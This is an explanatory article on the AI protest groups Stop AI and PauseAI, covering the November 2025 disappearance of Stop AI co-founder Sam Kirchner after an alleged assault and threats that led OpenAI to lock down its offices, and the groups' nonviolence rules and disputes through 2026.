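# The November 2025 Stop AI co-founder incident and nonviolence rules in AI protest groups

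## Stop AI, PauseAI and their approaches to protest before November 2025

Stop AI is a protest group in the San Francisco Bay Area that wants a permanent worldwide ban on superintelligence, or AI that would far exceed human ability in nearly every field. Its members practise civil disobedience, openly breaking laws without violence and accepting arrest. PauseAI, an older international network, asks for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems and stays within the law. In November 2025, Stop AI expelled and publicly disavowed its co-founder Sam Kirchner, whom it accused of assaulting a fellow member. That same month, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, told staff in San Francisco to shelter in place. Callers had told police that Kirchner was threatening to murder people at its offices, according to Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*. Kirchner disappeared. Both groups had forbidden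 violence long before, and the episode started an argument about the value of such rules and whether warnings of human extinction make violence more likely.

### A pause or a ban

Both groups believe that companies may soon build superintelligence and that it may kill everyone. The idea also has supporters well outside the protest movement. Morgan (2026), who interviewed Stop AI members for the magazine UnHerd, points to a March 2023 letter in which more than 1,000 technology leaders and experts called for a pause in AI development. Later that year, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind acknowledged an extinction risk comparable to pandemics or nuclear war. Experts disagree widely about how large the risk is. According to KQED's *OpenAI Critic Arrested for SF Protest Ahead of Activist Group's Criminal Trial*, Stop AI's members like to cite the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, who has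 put it at 20%.

Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch entrepreneur, founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023. The March letter inspired its name, and the letter's publisher, the Future of Life Institute, is now PauseAI's largest single funder, Goldman reports. According to Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*, PauseAI demands a "temporary pause on the training of the most powerful general AI systems". PauseAI US, which Holly Elmore leads, is a separate organisation that lobbies lawmakers and holds lawful demonstrations. On its fundraising page, the group writes of "not building superhuman AI until we understand how to control it".

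Stop AI wants a permanent ban on artificial general intelligence (AGI), rather than a pause until it is shown to be safe. In a written proposal, the group defines AGI as a system more capable than any one person across all domains, and says that AI companies are trying to build it. Stop AI argues that such a system could take over AI research, improve its own design and become a superintelligence that nobody can switch off. It also argues that no experiment could show in advance that the system would never come to want something that leads to human extinction. The choice between a pause and a permanent ban therefore depends on the standard of proof. A pause makes sense if researchers might one day show a system to be safe enough, but waiting achieves nothing for someone who demands proof that it will be safe forever and thinks such proof is impossible.

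Stop AI wants governments to destroy every general-purpose model at or above the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, and any neural network trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. It also wants them to ban AI-generated text, images, audio and video. As a precaution, it would lower the training cap to 10^12 operations, which it likens to the power of IBM's Watson computer. The comparison is mistaken because the cap is a total number of operations, while Watson's power is a speed, about 80 trillion operations per second. A recent phone can perform 10^12 operations in about a second, so the lower cap would cover almost every neural network in practical use.

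Stop AI argues that its members will lose little by acting early if AGI takes longer than they fear, but that everyone will die if it arrives in a year or two and nobody has acted. Wynd Kaufmyn, a retired computer science teacher who became one of the group's organisers, told reporters in November 2025 that she saw a credible risk of extinction within one to three years.

### The split from PauseAI

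Before Stop AI existed, Kirchner protested under the name "No AGI". Transformer traces Stop AI to an informal hashtag of that name, while *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes No AGI as a separate group alongside Stop AI and PauseAI. The groups' circles overlapped at first, and PauseAI organised one of its protests in 2024 jointly with Kirchner.

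Guido Reichstadter, the other main founder, had a longer record of protest. He had worked as a jeweller for 20 years, according to Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric*, by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher and persistent critic of both groups. In 2022 he went on a two-week hunger strike in Miami over climate change, then spent 28 hours on top of a bridge in Washington over the Supreme Court's abortion ruling. He met Kirchner through PauseAI and came to San Francisco in 2024. A July 2025 press release from Stop AI (2025) also names Derek Allen as a co-founder.

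Three accounts of the break with PauseAI give the same cause, a disagreement about breaking the law. According to Morgan, Kirchner and Reichstadter bonded over civil resistance, which PauseAI does not allow, so they started their own group. PauseAI, quoted in Transformer, says its leadership "did not allow" the two "to do illegal direct actions". Elmore told Goldman, "I kicked them out." Only Elmore describes an expulsion, and none of the three accounts describes a quarrel about violence. PauseAI US has since maintained that it has never worked with Stop AI.

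### Blockades and the necessity defence

According to Techdirt's chronology, Kirchner and Reichstadter blocked the road in front of OpenAI on 12 September 2024 and the company's entrance on 24 September and 21 October. The organisers announced the October blockade beforehand. They planned to sit at the gate until police arrested them, return when released, and repeat this until a judge kept them in custody. They would plead necessity at trial, and they thought that winning might leave them free to block AI offices as often as they liked. This was optimistic, because a jury's acquittal in one case does not bind other courts.

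The necessity defence excuses a crime that someone commits to prevent a greater harm. In California the defendant must prove, among other things, that there was an emergency, that no adequate legal alternative existed, and that a reasonable person would also have thought the act necessary. Climate activists have tried the defence with mixed results. For Stop AI, the first two points were hard to prove, because the harm was a forecast and PauseAI was opposing it by lawful means.

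The best-documented blockade took place on 22 February 2025, a Saturday, when OpenAI's offices were closed. KQED reported that Reichstadter put a steel chain through the front door handles and locked it, and that he and others sat down in front. The San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business After Chaining Doors* (2026) adds that OpenAI called 911 and that officers offered to let the protest continue a few feet away, on the public sidewalk. The protesters refused, and police cited them and cut the chain.

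Reports differ on whom the police arrested that day. Fox LA's *'Stop AI' organization protest outside OpenAI headquarters* reports three arrests for trespassing, citing the San Francisco Chronicle. Techdirt, relying on a student newspaper, names the three as Reichstadter, Allen and Jacob Freeman. KQED, whose reporter photographed the scene, lists Kaufmyn among several people police detained, and prosecutors later took Kaufmyn to trial over that day's events. The accounts may be compatible, because police in California can release a person with a citation, a written order to appear in court, instead of booking them into jail, and reporters may have counted such people differently.

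Sources also disagree about the trial dates. Techdirt reports that Kirchner and Reichstadter went on trial on 6 January 2025 over the 2024 blockades, and that a jury trial of those two with Allen and Kaufmyn opened on 20 October 2025. Neither date fits the reports from court. Levy (2025), *Trial for Stop-AI activists begins*, covered a 21 November session that the local station KALW billed as the trial, but it was a hearing that ended with a new date of 5 December. KQED then reported a further delay, to 29 January 2026, and named three defendants, Kirchner, Reichstadter and Kaufmyn. When Kaufmyn's trial opened in 2026, Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* described her as the first member to stand trial in San Francisco. Techdirt's two dates were probably court appearances at which no jury heard evidence.

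The defendants did not deny blocking the doors. They wanted a jury to hear about the risk of extinction from AI, and they wanted Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to testify. On 3 November 2025, a man climbed onto the stage of a San Francisco theatre, where Altman was appearing with the basketball coach Steve Kerr, and served Altman with a subpoena. Stop AI announced that "our public defender" had done it; Transformer describes the man as someone from the public defender's office, and Morgan as an investigator. The incident made national news. Altman's lawyers challenged the subpoena, and the court quashed it in December.

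Kaufmyn's lawyer, Rose Mishaan, still planned to argue necessity, and Stuart Russell, a well-known AI researcher at Berkeley, testified as an expert witness. The jury convicted Kaufmyn on all four misdemeanour counts. According to Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*, the judge then dismissed one of them, interference with a business, over what Mishaan described as First Amendment issues. Kaufmyn received a 14-day sentence, reduced to seven days with credit. International Business Times UK's *'Regain Your Humanity'* (2026) reported that she began serving it on 14 August 2026, perhaps the first person to go to jail for an anti-AI protest. The Israeli site ynet wrote in *הראשונה בעולם* (2026) that the feared danger had not persuaded the jury that breaking the law was justified. That would mean the jurors considered necessity and rejected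 it, though neither Gazetteer SF nor the prosecutors mention whether the judge instructed them on the defence.

### Stop AI's rule on violence and the theory behind it

Stop AI accepted lawbreaking but ruled out violence. The group promised in its proposal, "We will never turn violent," and undertook to condemn anyone who did. Members who mused or joked about violence got one warning and then a ban. *You can't trust violence*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, notes that Stop AI counts property damage as violence. Protesters could still chain and padlock a door under such a rule, since this shuts the door without breaking it. The rule did not cover verbal abuse. In February 2025 a Stop AI protester took the stage at an effective altruism conference and called the speaker, the chair of a trust that helps govern Anthropic, a murderer.

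The proposal's argument for nonviolence is practical. Stop AI wrote that violence "will not work" and conceded in the same sentence that peaceful disobedience may not work either. The strength of a rule based only on effectiveness depends on each member's confidence in the peaceful method, so evidence for that method matters more than it would in a group of religious pacifists.

The standard theory of nonviolent protest comes from Gene Sharp, an American political scientist. In *The Politics of Nonviolent Action* (1973), he argued that rulers depend on the cooperation of the people they rule, who can withdraw it. He listed 198 methods in three categories: protest and persuasion, such as marches and vigils; noncooperation, such as strikes and boycotts; and intervention, such as sit-ins, obstruction and fasts. Stop AI's best-known actions are interventions. The list also includes "seeking imprisonment",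 which fits the members' readiness to go to jail. But in Sharp's theory, protest works through people whose cooperation the opponent needs. OpenAI needs its engineers, investors and customers, and the protesters sitting at its door were not among them.

Stop AI took its figures from the work of Erica Chenoweth. In 2008, Chenoweth and Maria Stephan published a comparison of 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006, almost all of which aimed to bring down a government, expel an occupier or win a territory's independence. They counted a campaign as a success if it reached its stated goal and had a discernible effect on the outcome. By that test, 53% of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26% of the violent ones. They attributed the gap largely to peaceful campaigns attracting more people, from more walks of life, which makes soldiers and officials more likely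 to change sides. Chenoweth later added that no campaign in the data had failed if at least 3.5% of the population actively took part at its peak.

Stop AI planned to reach 3.5% of Americans, roughly 12 million people, through civil disobedience and ordinary protest, and then turn to China and Russia. The inference is weak at several points. The proposal extends the figure from overthrowing "a tyrannical government" to winning "high level political demands", which the study did not measure. A government falls when enough of its own people stop obeying it, but a ban on superintelligence needs a working state to pass the law, enforce it for decades and persuade rival states to do the same. The 3.5% figure also describes movements that had already grown huge, and they may have grown because they were winning. Chenoweth has cautioned against treating the figure as a prescription and has since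 identified exceptions.

Stop AI's other precedent was Just Stop Oil, a British group that blocked roads. Stop AI credited it with ending new oil and gas licences in the United Kingdom. This is a closer comparison because Just Stop Oil's goal was a single policy. But the Labour Party had promised to end new licences before it won the 2024 election, and it is hard to tell how much the blockades influenced Labour.

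### The group in autumn 2025

Stop AI had about twenty people and a target of 12 million. The Register, a technology news site, counted four full-time members in Oakland and some 15 part-time volunteers, according to Techdirt. KQED reports that most of them had once shared a house in West Oakland.

By then the group had also lost Reichstadter. Morgan writes that he "left" in August 2025 amid internal disputes, while Stop AI said in April 2026 that both he and Kirchner "were removed" during 2025. The August date is plausible, since the press release of 24 July still lists Reichstadter as a contact. If it is right, his best-known protest, a 30-day hunger strike outside Anthropic's offices that began on 1 September, was not formally Stop AI's, although KALW credited the group with it. He kept some ties to the group in any case. He remained a co-defendant and stood beside Kaufmyn at the November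 hearing, and Gazetteer SF described him the following year as still "currently affiliated" with Stop AI.

On 28 October 2025 the members elected a new leader, Matthew Hall, who goes by Yakko. Levy calls him the "interim leader". Hall wanted the group to talk about more than extinction. He told a student newspaper that he felt obliged to warn people, but that "when people get too scared they just kind of shut down". Kirchner, who had told an interviewer that extinction was the group's "primary concern", was still a member.

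## The alleged assault, the disappearance and the OpenAI lockdown in November 2025

The disagreement about how much to frighten people broke up a Stop AI planning meeting on Sunday 16 November 2025, according to Hall and Kaufmyn. They later told The Atlantic, whose early December article gives the fullest account of that week, that Kirchner objected to the wording of some messaging for a coming demonstration and became very upset. He left, saying he would go ahead with his own idea alone. Hall thought the other members' doubts about Kirchner's gloomy messaging had made him feel "betrayed and scared". The public accounts do not include Kirchner's version. Neither The Atlantic nor WIRED, the technology magazine that first reported the lockdown, could reach him.

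### The alleged assault and the days after it

According to Hall, Kirchner confronted him that evening and demanded access to the group's money. Hall said Kirchner's demeanour made him worry about what the money might be for. He said he refused, and Kirchner punched him several times in the head.

Hall is the only witness to have described the punches publicly. Kaufmyn was not there, but she went with him to the hospital, where both say staff examined him for concussion. Hall showed The Atlantic's reporter his emergency room discharge form, which is good evidence that he sought treatment but not of who hit him. Stop AI claims that Kirchner admitted the assault, and an admission would be stronger evidence. The group wrote that members met him later the same day, and that he "accepted responsibility" and agreed to acknowledge publicly what he had done. It did not say who was at that meeting,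 and Kirchner does not appear to have made the public acknowledgement.

Hall said he spoke with an apologetic Kirchner the next morning, Monday 17 November. There may have been two conversations, or one of the two accounts may have the day wrong. Hall said that Kirchner seemed torn, complained about how slowly the movement was going, and doubted that nonviolence was working. Hall believed Kirchner's exact words were that the "nonviolence ship has sailed for me". This is the most direct evidence that Kirchner had turned away from nonviolence, but it rests solely on the memory of Hall, the alleged victim. Even if quoted exactly, the words do not amount to a plan to hurt anyone.

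Hall and Kaufmyn told The Atlantic that members called the San Francisco police at this point, but that nothing came of it. For the next few days the group dealt with the matter privately. Its members had decided that Kirchner could no longer belong to Stop AI but thought the situation was manageable. They were still in contact with him on the evening of Thursday 20 November.

### Friday 21 November

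Just before 4 a.m. on Friday, Kirchner posted on X, "I am no longer part of Stop AI." KQED places this post after the group's public statement of 22 November, but WIRED had already mentioned it in its report on the lockdown. Kirchner therefore announced his departure before Stop AI announced that it had expelled him. The post also suggests he was still online a few hours before anyone noticed he was missing.

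Stop AI had invited reporters to the courthouse steps at 8 a.m. According to Techdirt, the invitation listed Kirchner among the speakers, but only Reichstadter and Kaufmyn are reported to have spoken. Kirchner also missed the hearing that followed, which was in a misdemeanour case, and Judge Maria Evangelista issued a bench warrant for his arrest. The warrant was for failing to appear and was unrelated to the alleged assault or any threat. Sources disagree about which protest the hearing concerned. The Atlantic connects it to the February 2025 blockade, while Levy connects it to one in 2024. KQED's description of the charges covers protests in both years.

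Members went to Kirchner's flat in West Oakland and found it unlocked and empty. The Atlantic reports that they went because he had missed the hearing, while Stop AI said only that they went on Friday morning. Remmelt Ellen, an activist with the group, wrote that Kirchner had left his laptop and phone behind, and The Atlantic reports that he had taken his bicycle. Members then contacted the police again and warned several AI companies that they did not know where he was and that he might be dangerous.

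Shortly before 11 a.m., someone called 911 about a man who was allegedly making threats and intending to harm people at 550 Terry Francois Boulevard, near OpenAI's offices in the Mission Bay district. WIRED found the call in data from Citizen, an app that tracks emergency calls. In a police radio recording archived by the app, police named the suspect and said he might have bought weapons and might be planning to target other OpenAI sites.

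That afternoon, OpenAI told its San Francisco staff to stay inside. A member of its internal communications team wrote on Slack that a man from Stop AI had "expressed interest in causing physical harm to OpenAI employees" and had previously been at the company's San Francisco sites. The team also circulated three pictures of him. Later, a senior member of the security team wrote that there was "no indication of active threat activity" and that the company was taking precautions while it continued its assessment. OpenAI told employees to remove their badges when they left the building and to avoid wearing clothes with its logo. The company gave WIRED no statement before publication and did not respond to KQED two weeks later.

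WIRED did not name the man, although the police had named him over the radio and OpenAI had done so on Slack. The public learned his name from his own group, Stop AI, which published it the next day.

### Stop AI's public statement

Stop AI posted a statement on X on Saturday 22 November. The group affirmed its commitment to nonviolence and to a permanent ban on superintelligence, then accused Kirchner of assaulting a member who had refused to give him access to funds. It disavowed his actions "in the strongest possible terms" and called him "one of our members", without mentioning that he had co-founded the group.

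The group said that it had kept Kirchner from getting the money, told the police that he might be a danger to AI developers, and expelled him. It said it had also taken steps to notify security staff at the major American companies developing superintelligence, and was publishing the statement to inform anyone else who might be affected. Stop AI did not date these warnings. According to The Atlantic's chronology, the companies heard nothing until Friday, four days after Kirchner, by Hall's account, told Hall that he had given up on nonviolence.

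Stop AI said it had not believed Kirchner was an immediate threat, or had a weapon or the means to get one. His apology and continued contact with the group make this understandable. But the group also wrote that his behaviour and his statements renouncing nonviolence had made the victim afraid that he might get a weapon and use it against AI company employees. Members were worried enough on Monday to call the police, and they could have warned the companies then too.

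The group said it did not know where Kirchner was or what he intended. It worried that he might be a danger to himself or others, but added, "We are unaware of any specific threat that has been issued."

The statement closed with a message to Kirchner, in which members said they cared about him and asked him to let them know he was okay. They wrote that, as far as they knew, he hadn't "yet crossed a line you can't come back from". The message ended, "We will NEVER pause. We WILL win."

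This ending drew criticism in the comments on *OpenAI Locks Down San Francisco Offices Following Alleged Threat From Activist*, an Effective Altruism Forum post by Jacobine (2025) that linked to WIRED's story. One commenter called the slogan "really inappropriate" at a time when hundreds of people were afraid that the group's co-founder might hurt them, and wrote that Kirchner's time working on AI issues "in any capacity has to be over". One user regretted in a reply that Stop AI did not seem to agree. Another defended the remark about not having crossed a line, saying the group presumably meant that Kirchner had not harmed anyone yet.

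That defence does not quite work, because Stop AI had just accused him of assault. The group more likely meant that he had done nothing irreversible. The slogan is harder to defend. The group may have meant to reassure a man who thought the movement was too slow, but it put the slogan in a safety warning that frightened OpenAI employees would also read.

The critics had some reason to think Stop AI might take Kirchner back. When Gazetteer SF asked about him at a press conference before Kaufmyn's trial in 2026, she turned to the livestream camera and begged him to get in touch. She said they could all learn from past mistakes and "go forward in unity and fight this together".

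City Journal, a magazine published by the free-market think tank Manhattan Institute, blamed Stop AI for giving Kirchner a moral rationale for violence, but credited the group with publicising his disappearance and alerting the police.

### Conflicting accounts of threats and weapons

The police described a much more specific danger than Stop AI did. According to The Atlantic, they issued an internal bulletin that described Kirchner as armed and dangerous, after callers warned that he was threatening to buy high-powered weapons and kill people at OpenAI. The San Francisco Standard, a local news site quoted by Techdirt, also reported that people had called the police that day to say he had threatened to go to several OpenAI offices and "murder people".

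It is unclear how the callers knew this. The Atlantic writes that Kirchner's fellow activists made a series of 911 calls, yet Stop AI said the next day that it knew of no specific threat. One caller may have heard something from Kirchner that the group's leaders had not, or a caller may have described a fear that the police recorded as a threat. Recordings of the calls might settle this, but none appears to be public.

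OpenAI's Slack message does not resolve the conflict, because the company did not say where its information came from. Stop AI had been warning AI companies and the police had received calls, so OpenAI may have been repeating what Stop AI or the police had told it. The police, OpenAI and Stop AI all treated Kirchner as a possible danger, but their agreement is weak evidence that he made a threat, because all three may have been relying on the same few people.

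The accounts also disagree about the money. City Journal, citing Stop AI, wrote that Kirchner had assaulted a member "who refused to let him purchase a weapon with organization funds". The group had written only that the victim feared he might procure a weapon. Hall told The Atlantic that he had been concerned about how Kirchner might use the money, which suggests that he did not know. City Journal thus presented the victim's fear as Kirchner's stated purpose. It also wrote that Kirchner vanished two days after the assault, but by The Atlantic's dates it was almost five days.

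City Journal wrote that it remained unclear whether the man reported in the 911 call as making threats near OpenAI was Kirchner. WIRED reported that the man police named in the radio recording had announced hours earlier that he was no longer part of Stop AI, which matches Kirchner's post. The police were therefore looking for Kirchner, but this does not show that anyone had seen him near the offices.

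Some later reports made the story more dramatic. Futurism's *Anti-AI Activist on the Run as Police Warn That He's Armed* relied on The Atlantic but said that Kirchner had allegedly threatened to "shoot and kill" OpenAI employees and was hiding from the police. Stop AI members had told The Atlantic that they did not think he was a danger to the public. The order of events also suggests he did not flee a manhunt. The judge issued the warrant because he was already absent, and the callers' warnings came later that morning. Gazetteer SF reversed this order when it reported that he vanished in December, after the police had warned about him. He might still have left because he feared arrest for the alleged assault, or stayed away after learning that the police were looking for him, but there is no public evidence of either.

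None of these accounts gives evidence that Kirchner obtained a weapon or mentions any criminal charge over the alleged punches or threats.

### The search for Kirchner

Kirchner's friends told The Atlantic that they had looked for him every day for nearly two weeks. Kaufmyn and another activist suspected that he was camping somewhere. SFGATE's *Bay Area tech activist's dramatic disappearance leads to grueling search* reported in December that Hall, who accused Kirchner of punching him, had joined the search. The police were also looking for Kirchner, and in early December they were still warning that he could be armed and dangerous, according to the San Francisco Standard.

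Kaufmyn stood trial in 2026 without Kirchner, and the San Francisco District Attorney did not mention him when announcing her conviction. A bench warrant normally stays in force until police arrest the person or a judge recalls it, so Kirchner would probably still face arrest if he returned.

Gazetteer SF reported that nobody in Stop AI had seen Kirchner between his disappearance and Kaufmyn's trial. In mid-April 2026, Goldman wrote that he was "still missing", and he had still not been found when The Wall Street Journal returned to the story in July. קאהאן (2026), in *מוביל בתנועת ההתנגדות ל-AI נעלם והפעילים מתכוננים למלחמה*, drew on the Journal's reporting for the Israeli site ynet and linked the disappearance to Kirchner's growing frustration with the pace of nonviolent protest. Hall had given much the same explanation in December 2025. No newer information about Kirchner's whereabouts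 seems to have emerged by early December 2026.

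## How the groups restated and applied nonviolence up to December 2026

Kirchner had once been involved in PauseAI, and Elmore's PauseAI US responded to the lockdown with a statement, which Jacobine's forum post reproduced below WIRED's story. The group condemned "violence and threats of violence categorically" and said that its volunteers must sign an agreement to stay nonviolent and obey the law. Organisers plan each protest in consultation with the authorities and any security staff at the site, and they assign a volunteer to keep the sidewalk clear. They also inspect signs and reject some, such as those with pictures of blood or figures of speech that someone could mistake for a threat.

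PauseAI US stressed that Stop AI was a completely separate organisation and that the two had never worked together. But it disclosed that it had held a protest with Kirchner outside OpenAI's Mission campus on 12 February 2024. It said it had been the main organiser and that the protest had followed its usual rules. This is consistent with its claim that the two groups had never worked together, because Kirchner had not yet co-founded Stop AI. But it also means that he had protested under PauseAI US's rules before he sought looser ones.

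### What each group means by nonviolence

Maxime Fournes, PauseAI's chief executive, described his network's protests to The Atlantic as people "standing at the same place and maybe speaking a message", without blocking anyone's way. The magazine reported that PauseAI counts property damage as violence. PauseAI also bars volunteers from chaining themselves to doors, barricading gates, trespassing or otherwise interfering with an AI company's work, which rules out most of the tactics Stop AI is known for.

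PauseAI's written rules also cover speech. In the *Protesters Code of Conduct*, protesters pledge to avoid "physical or verbal aggression", offensive language and derogatory remarks, and to report threatening behaviour to the organisers or the police. They also promise "action over doom", meaning they will talk about solutions. A separate *Code of Conduct* covers PauseAI's events and online forums, where members should "critique ideas, not people". The penalties range from an informal conversation to a permanent ban and, where appropriate, a referral to the authorities. PauseAI promises to handle reports discreetly but reserves the right to share information without consent if there is a risk of serious harm.

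| | Stop AI | PauseAI | PauseAI US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harming people | Forbidden, as is joking about it | Forbidden, as are threats | Forbidden, as are threats |
| Damaging property | Forbidden as violence | Forbidden as violence | Forbidden as lawbreaking |
| Breaking the law peacefully | Allowed, and central to its protests | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Hunger strikes | No stated rule; a co-founder held one in 2025 | No stated rule | No stated rule |
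| Attacking someone's character | No stated ban | Forbidden | No stated ban |

Stop AI and PauseAI therefore disagree mainly about lawbreaking, while PauseAI and PauseAI US disagree about how to talk about their opponents. Stop AI has also talked about its opponents harshly. Transformer described the group's approach to the rest of the AI safety world as "extremely adversarial".

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

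On 10 April 2026, someone attacked Altman's San Francisco home with an incendiary weapon, and police arrested a 20-year-old, Daniel Moreno-Gama. According to Goldman, he allegedly tried to firebomb the house, and also went to OpenAI's headquarters, where he tried to shatter the glass doors with a chair and threatened to burn it down. He has pleaded not guilty. PauseAI and Stop AI both condemned the attack and said he had never been a member, but both had come across him online.

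PauseAI said in its *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) that the suspect had joined its public Discord chat server about two years earlier and had posted 34 messages. None contained an explicit call to violence, but moderators had found one ambiguous and warned him. He had held no role, attended no events and taken part in no campaigns.

PauseAI did not identify the message that led to the warning. Goldman quotes one from 3 December 2025, less than two weeks after the OpenAI lockdown: "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." A volunteer might write the same words to get people to sign a petition, though they look ominous in hindsight. Banning everyone who wrote like that would exclude many campaigners.

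PauseAI banned Moreno-Gama after hearing of the attack. The network normally deletes the messages of anyone it bans, a routine meant for spammers and bullies. A moderator began deleting his messages, but stopped when colleagues realised that investigators might need them as evidence in a criminal case.

Stop AI's contact with him was shorter. The group wrote that he joined its public forum several months before the alleged crimes, introduced himself and asked, "Will speaking about violence get me banned?" By its account, he received a firm yes and never took part again. Stop AI added that its current leaders were committed to nonviolence "in both actions and statements", which is broader than its original promise never to turn violent.

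Both groups had an obvious interest in playing down the connection. PauseAI's account is easier to check because the group said how many messages there were and kept at least some of them. Stop AI's account is supported only by the group's own statements, though nothing in it is implausible.

### What the rules could and could not do

Stop AI's answer kept talk of violence off its forum, which was the purpose of the rule, but it could not remove whatever had prompted the question. The question alone was not a good reason to report him. Asking about forum rules is not a threat, and someone might ask because he hoped the group would ban such talk. The police would have had little to investigate.

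Stop AI had far more information in Kirchner's case, because its members knew him and had seen his behaviour change. They could keep him away from the money, expel him, look for him at home and warn people. *You can't trust violence* reports that its writer also phoned the security teams of AI companies after Kirchner disappeared. A written rule is not enough to make any of this happen, but it makes it easier for friends of the accused to act, because they have already agreed what they will not tolerate.

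Such rules let a group exclude a person, report them and disavow their actions. But once a group excludes someone, it stops hearing from them. Stop AI lost contact with Kirchner within five days of the alleged assault, and Moreno-Gama stopped posting on its forum as soon as he learned the rule. Disavowal mostly protects the people who remain. It shows the public and other members where the group stands, but the person disavowed has usually stopped listening by then.

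PauseAI pointed out in its defence that no rule can cover everyone who reads a public forum. Elmore told Goldman that the Discord server belonged to the global network, separate from the channels that PauseAI US uses for organising, and that Moreno-Gama "didn't get any further in onboarding". Her group vets who can speak for it, but anyone can read what it publishes.

PauseAI also argued that organised groups make violence less likely. Without them, it wrote, frightened people would act alone, with nobody to urge restraint or offer them a peaceful way to help. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's five co-leaders, similarly told Goldman that the group's work gives people "something other than violence to do". This is plausible but hard to test, because attacks that people are talked out of usually go unreported. Moreno-Gama had found both groups but did not join in either one's campaigns, and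 if the allegations against him are true, the offer of peaceful work did not keep him from violence.

After the attack, PauseAI also changed the reason it gave for its rule. The protesters' code gives a practical reason, that violence is "the quickest way to undermine our message". PauseAI's *Respectful dialogue will create the conditions for an AI pause* calls the attacks on Altman and his home "morally wrong" and says this matters more than their conflict with the network's objectives. It also rejects personal attacks as unethical, whether or not they work. A moral rule can still bind someone who has stopped believing that peaceful protest works, as Kirchner reportedly had.

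### PauseAI's break with PauseAI US

The attack had made it more damaging for outsiders to confuse the groups. In an essay calling for a mass movement on AI safety, Matilda da Rui and Fournes told readers that PauseAI US was "a distinct entity with a different leadership team and approach". But the two groups shared the PauseAI name, and people who saw Elmore's posts first could easily assume that the whole network endorsed them.

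By early September 2026, PauseAI had made the separation formal, telling supporters that it "officially disendorses current PauseAI US leadership" but still wanted to work with volunteers in the United States. It said its members criticise what people at AI companies do: "We do not attack their character. We do not make humans the problem." It wrote that such attacks conflicted with its commitment to nonviolence, both in principle and in their results, and that it did not expect to win by vilifying people it hoped to bring into talks.

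Elmore is blunt. In *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*, a fundraising appeal to effective altruists, she called working at an AI lab "evil" and "literally being the problem". On X she wrote that it is wrong to work for the AI companies, to defend them, or to have friends with a stake in destroying humanity. According to one critic's summary, she defends this approach by arguing that the world faces an emergency and that people find polite criticism too easy to ignore. In the same summary, she argues that an angry confrontation may be the first step towards changing someone's mind, and that calling people out also attracts donations and recruits.

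Many people who dislike Elmore's manner still objected to PauseAI's reasoning. They argued that judging someone's character is not violence, and that people have to make such judgements to decide whom to trust. A person's harmful actions, they said, are among the best evidence for doing so, and if Elmore had misjudged somebody, the remedy was to insist on accuracy. PauseAI's defenders replied that an organisation's members repeat what it publishes, and most of them cannot know a stranger's motives, so it should record what companies have done and leave judgements of character to individuals. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known author warning of extinction from AI, supported the separation without endorsing every reason for it. He wrote that in PauseAI's position he would be "frantic to sever ties".

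The critics are right to object to a definition of nonviolence that puts an insult in the same category as a firebomb. PauseAI US and PauseAI had both dealt with questions about a firebomb five months earlier, and neither had anything to gain from such a definition. PauseAI's wording was a little more careful than the critics allowed, however, since it said that attacks on character were "not aligned" with nonviolence but did not call them violent. PauseAI also did not need this argument, because its codes already ruled out name-calling and derogatory remarks, and it could have parted from PauseAI US on that basis alone.

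Participants in the same debate also discussed a blog post in which Elmore imagined a frightening incident persuading the world to pause AI, and asked what should happen to those responsible. She invoked the Nuremberg trials of Nazi leaders. Some readers took this as a call for violence by the state, since the Nuremberg judges sentenced men to death, partly for acts that no law had defined as crimes at the time. Others answered that societies use criminal trials in place of private revenge.

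On nonviolence, the second group has the better argument. PauseAI wants governments to enforce a pause, and governments enforce laws with police and prisons, so a nonviolence pledge that ruled out courts would also rule out the pause. But the comparison suggests retroactive punishment, which the United States Constitution forbids, and it gives AI developers a reason to fight a pause they might otherwise have accepted.

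One critic suspected that the break was about money. He claimed that a large funder had refused to support PauseAI, and that PauseAI had become afraid of upsetting funders and their allies, many of whom were angry with PauseAI US. PauseAI did not give this as a reason, but it may have both believed that personal attacks are wrong and worried that they would cost it funding.

### Civil disobedience in 2026

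Stop AI's supporters continued to accept arrest for peaceful lawbreaking, and the penalties grew. Goldman reports that Reichstadter was back in San Francisco County Jail in early December 2025, this time for allegedly violating a judge's order to stay away from OpenAI's premises. Kaufmyn went on trial in 2026. About 20 supporters came to her press conference on the City Hall steps that morning, and Gazetteer SF was the only news outlet there.

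One speaker was David Krueger, an AI researcher who founded the nonprofit Evitable, which Sizemore described as loosely affiliated with Stop AI. Krueger urged people to take direct, nonviolent action immediately, but he also said that AI companies had "put a gun to all of our heads". PauseAI US would probably have rejected a sign with that image.

Kaufmyn said that she was willing to accept the consequences. She faced up to a year in jail and guessed that she would get about 30 days, but she got 14 and had to serve seven. Judge Michael Begert's court also imposed fines and fees, which she could work off with 128 hours of community service. She told Gazetteer SF that the verdict made her "disappointed in humans", given what the jury had heard from Russell.

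The sentence also included an order to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters, which probably mattered more to Stop AI's strategy than the jail term. In the press release quoted in *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI* (2024), the group had claimed that a few people could "very easily" stop the development of AGI by repeatedly barricading offices and data centres. The organiser who posted the release hoped only to be "a thorn in OpenAI's side". Both plans need protesters who can return to the same entrance, and they cannot block it from 20 yards away. A second offence would mean defying a judge as well as trespassing. Kaufmyn's lawyer said they would challenge the order.

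Kaufmyn said that she and her fellow organisers were turning from AI executives to the legislators in City Hall, because "they're the ones that need to stop those companies". She hoped to win over the city's supervisors, starting with the board's president, Rafael Mandelman, whom she knew from her years at City College. PauseAI US does similar work in Washington. Kaufmyn's group was started because its founders found lobbying inadequate. It was now taking up lobbying, although she gave no sign of renouncing blockades.

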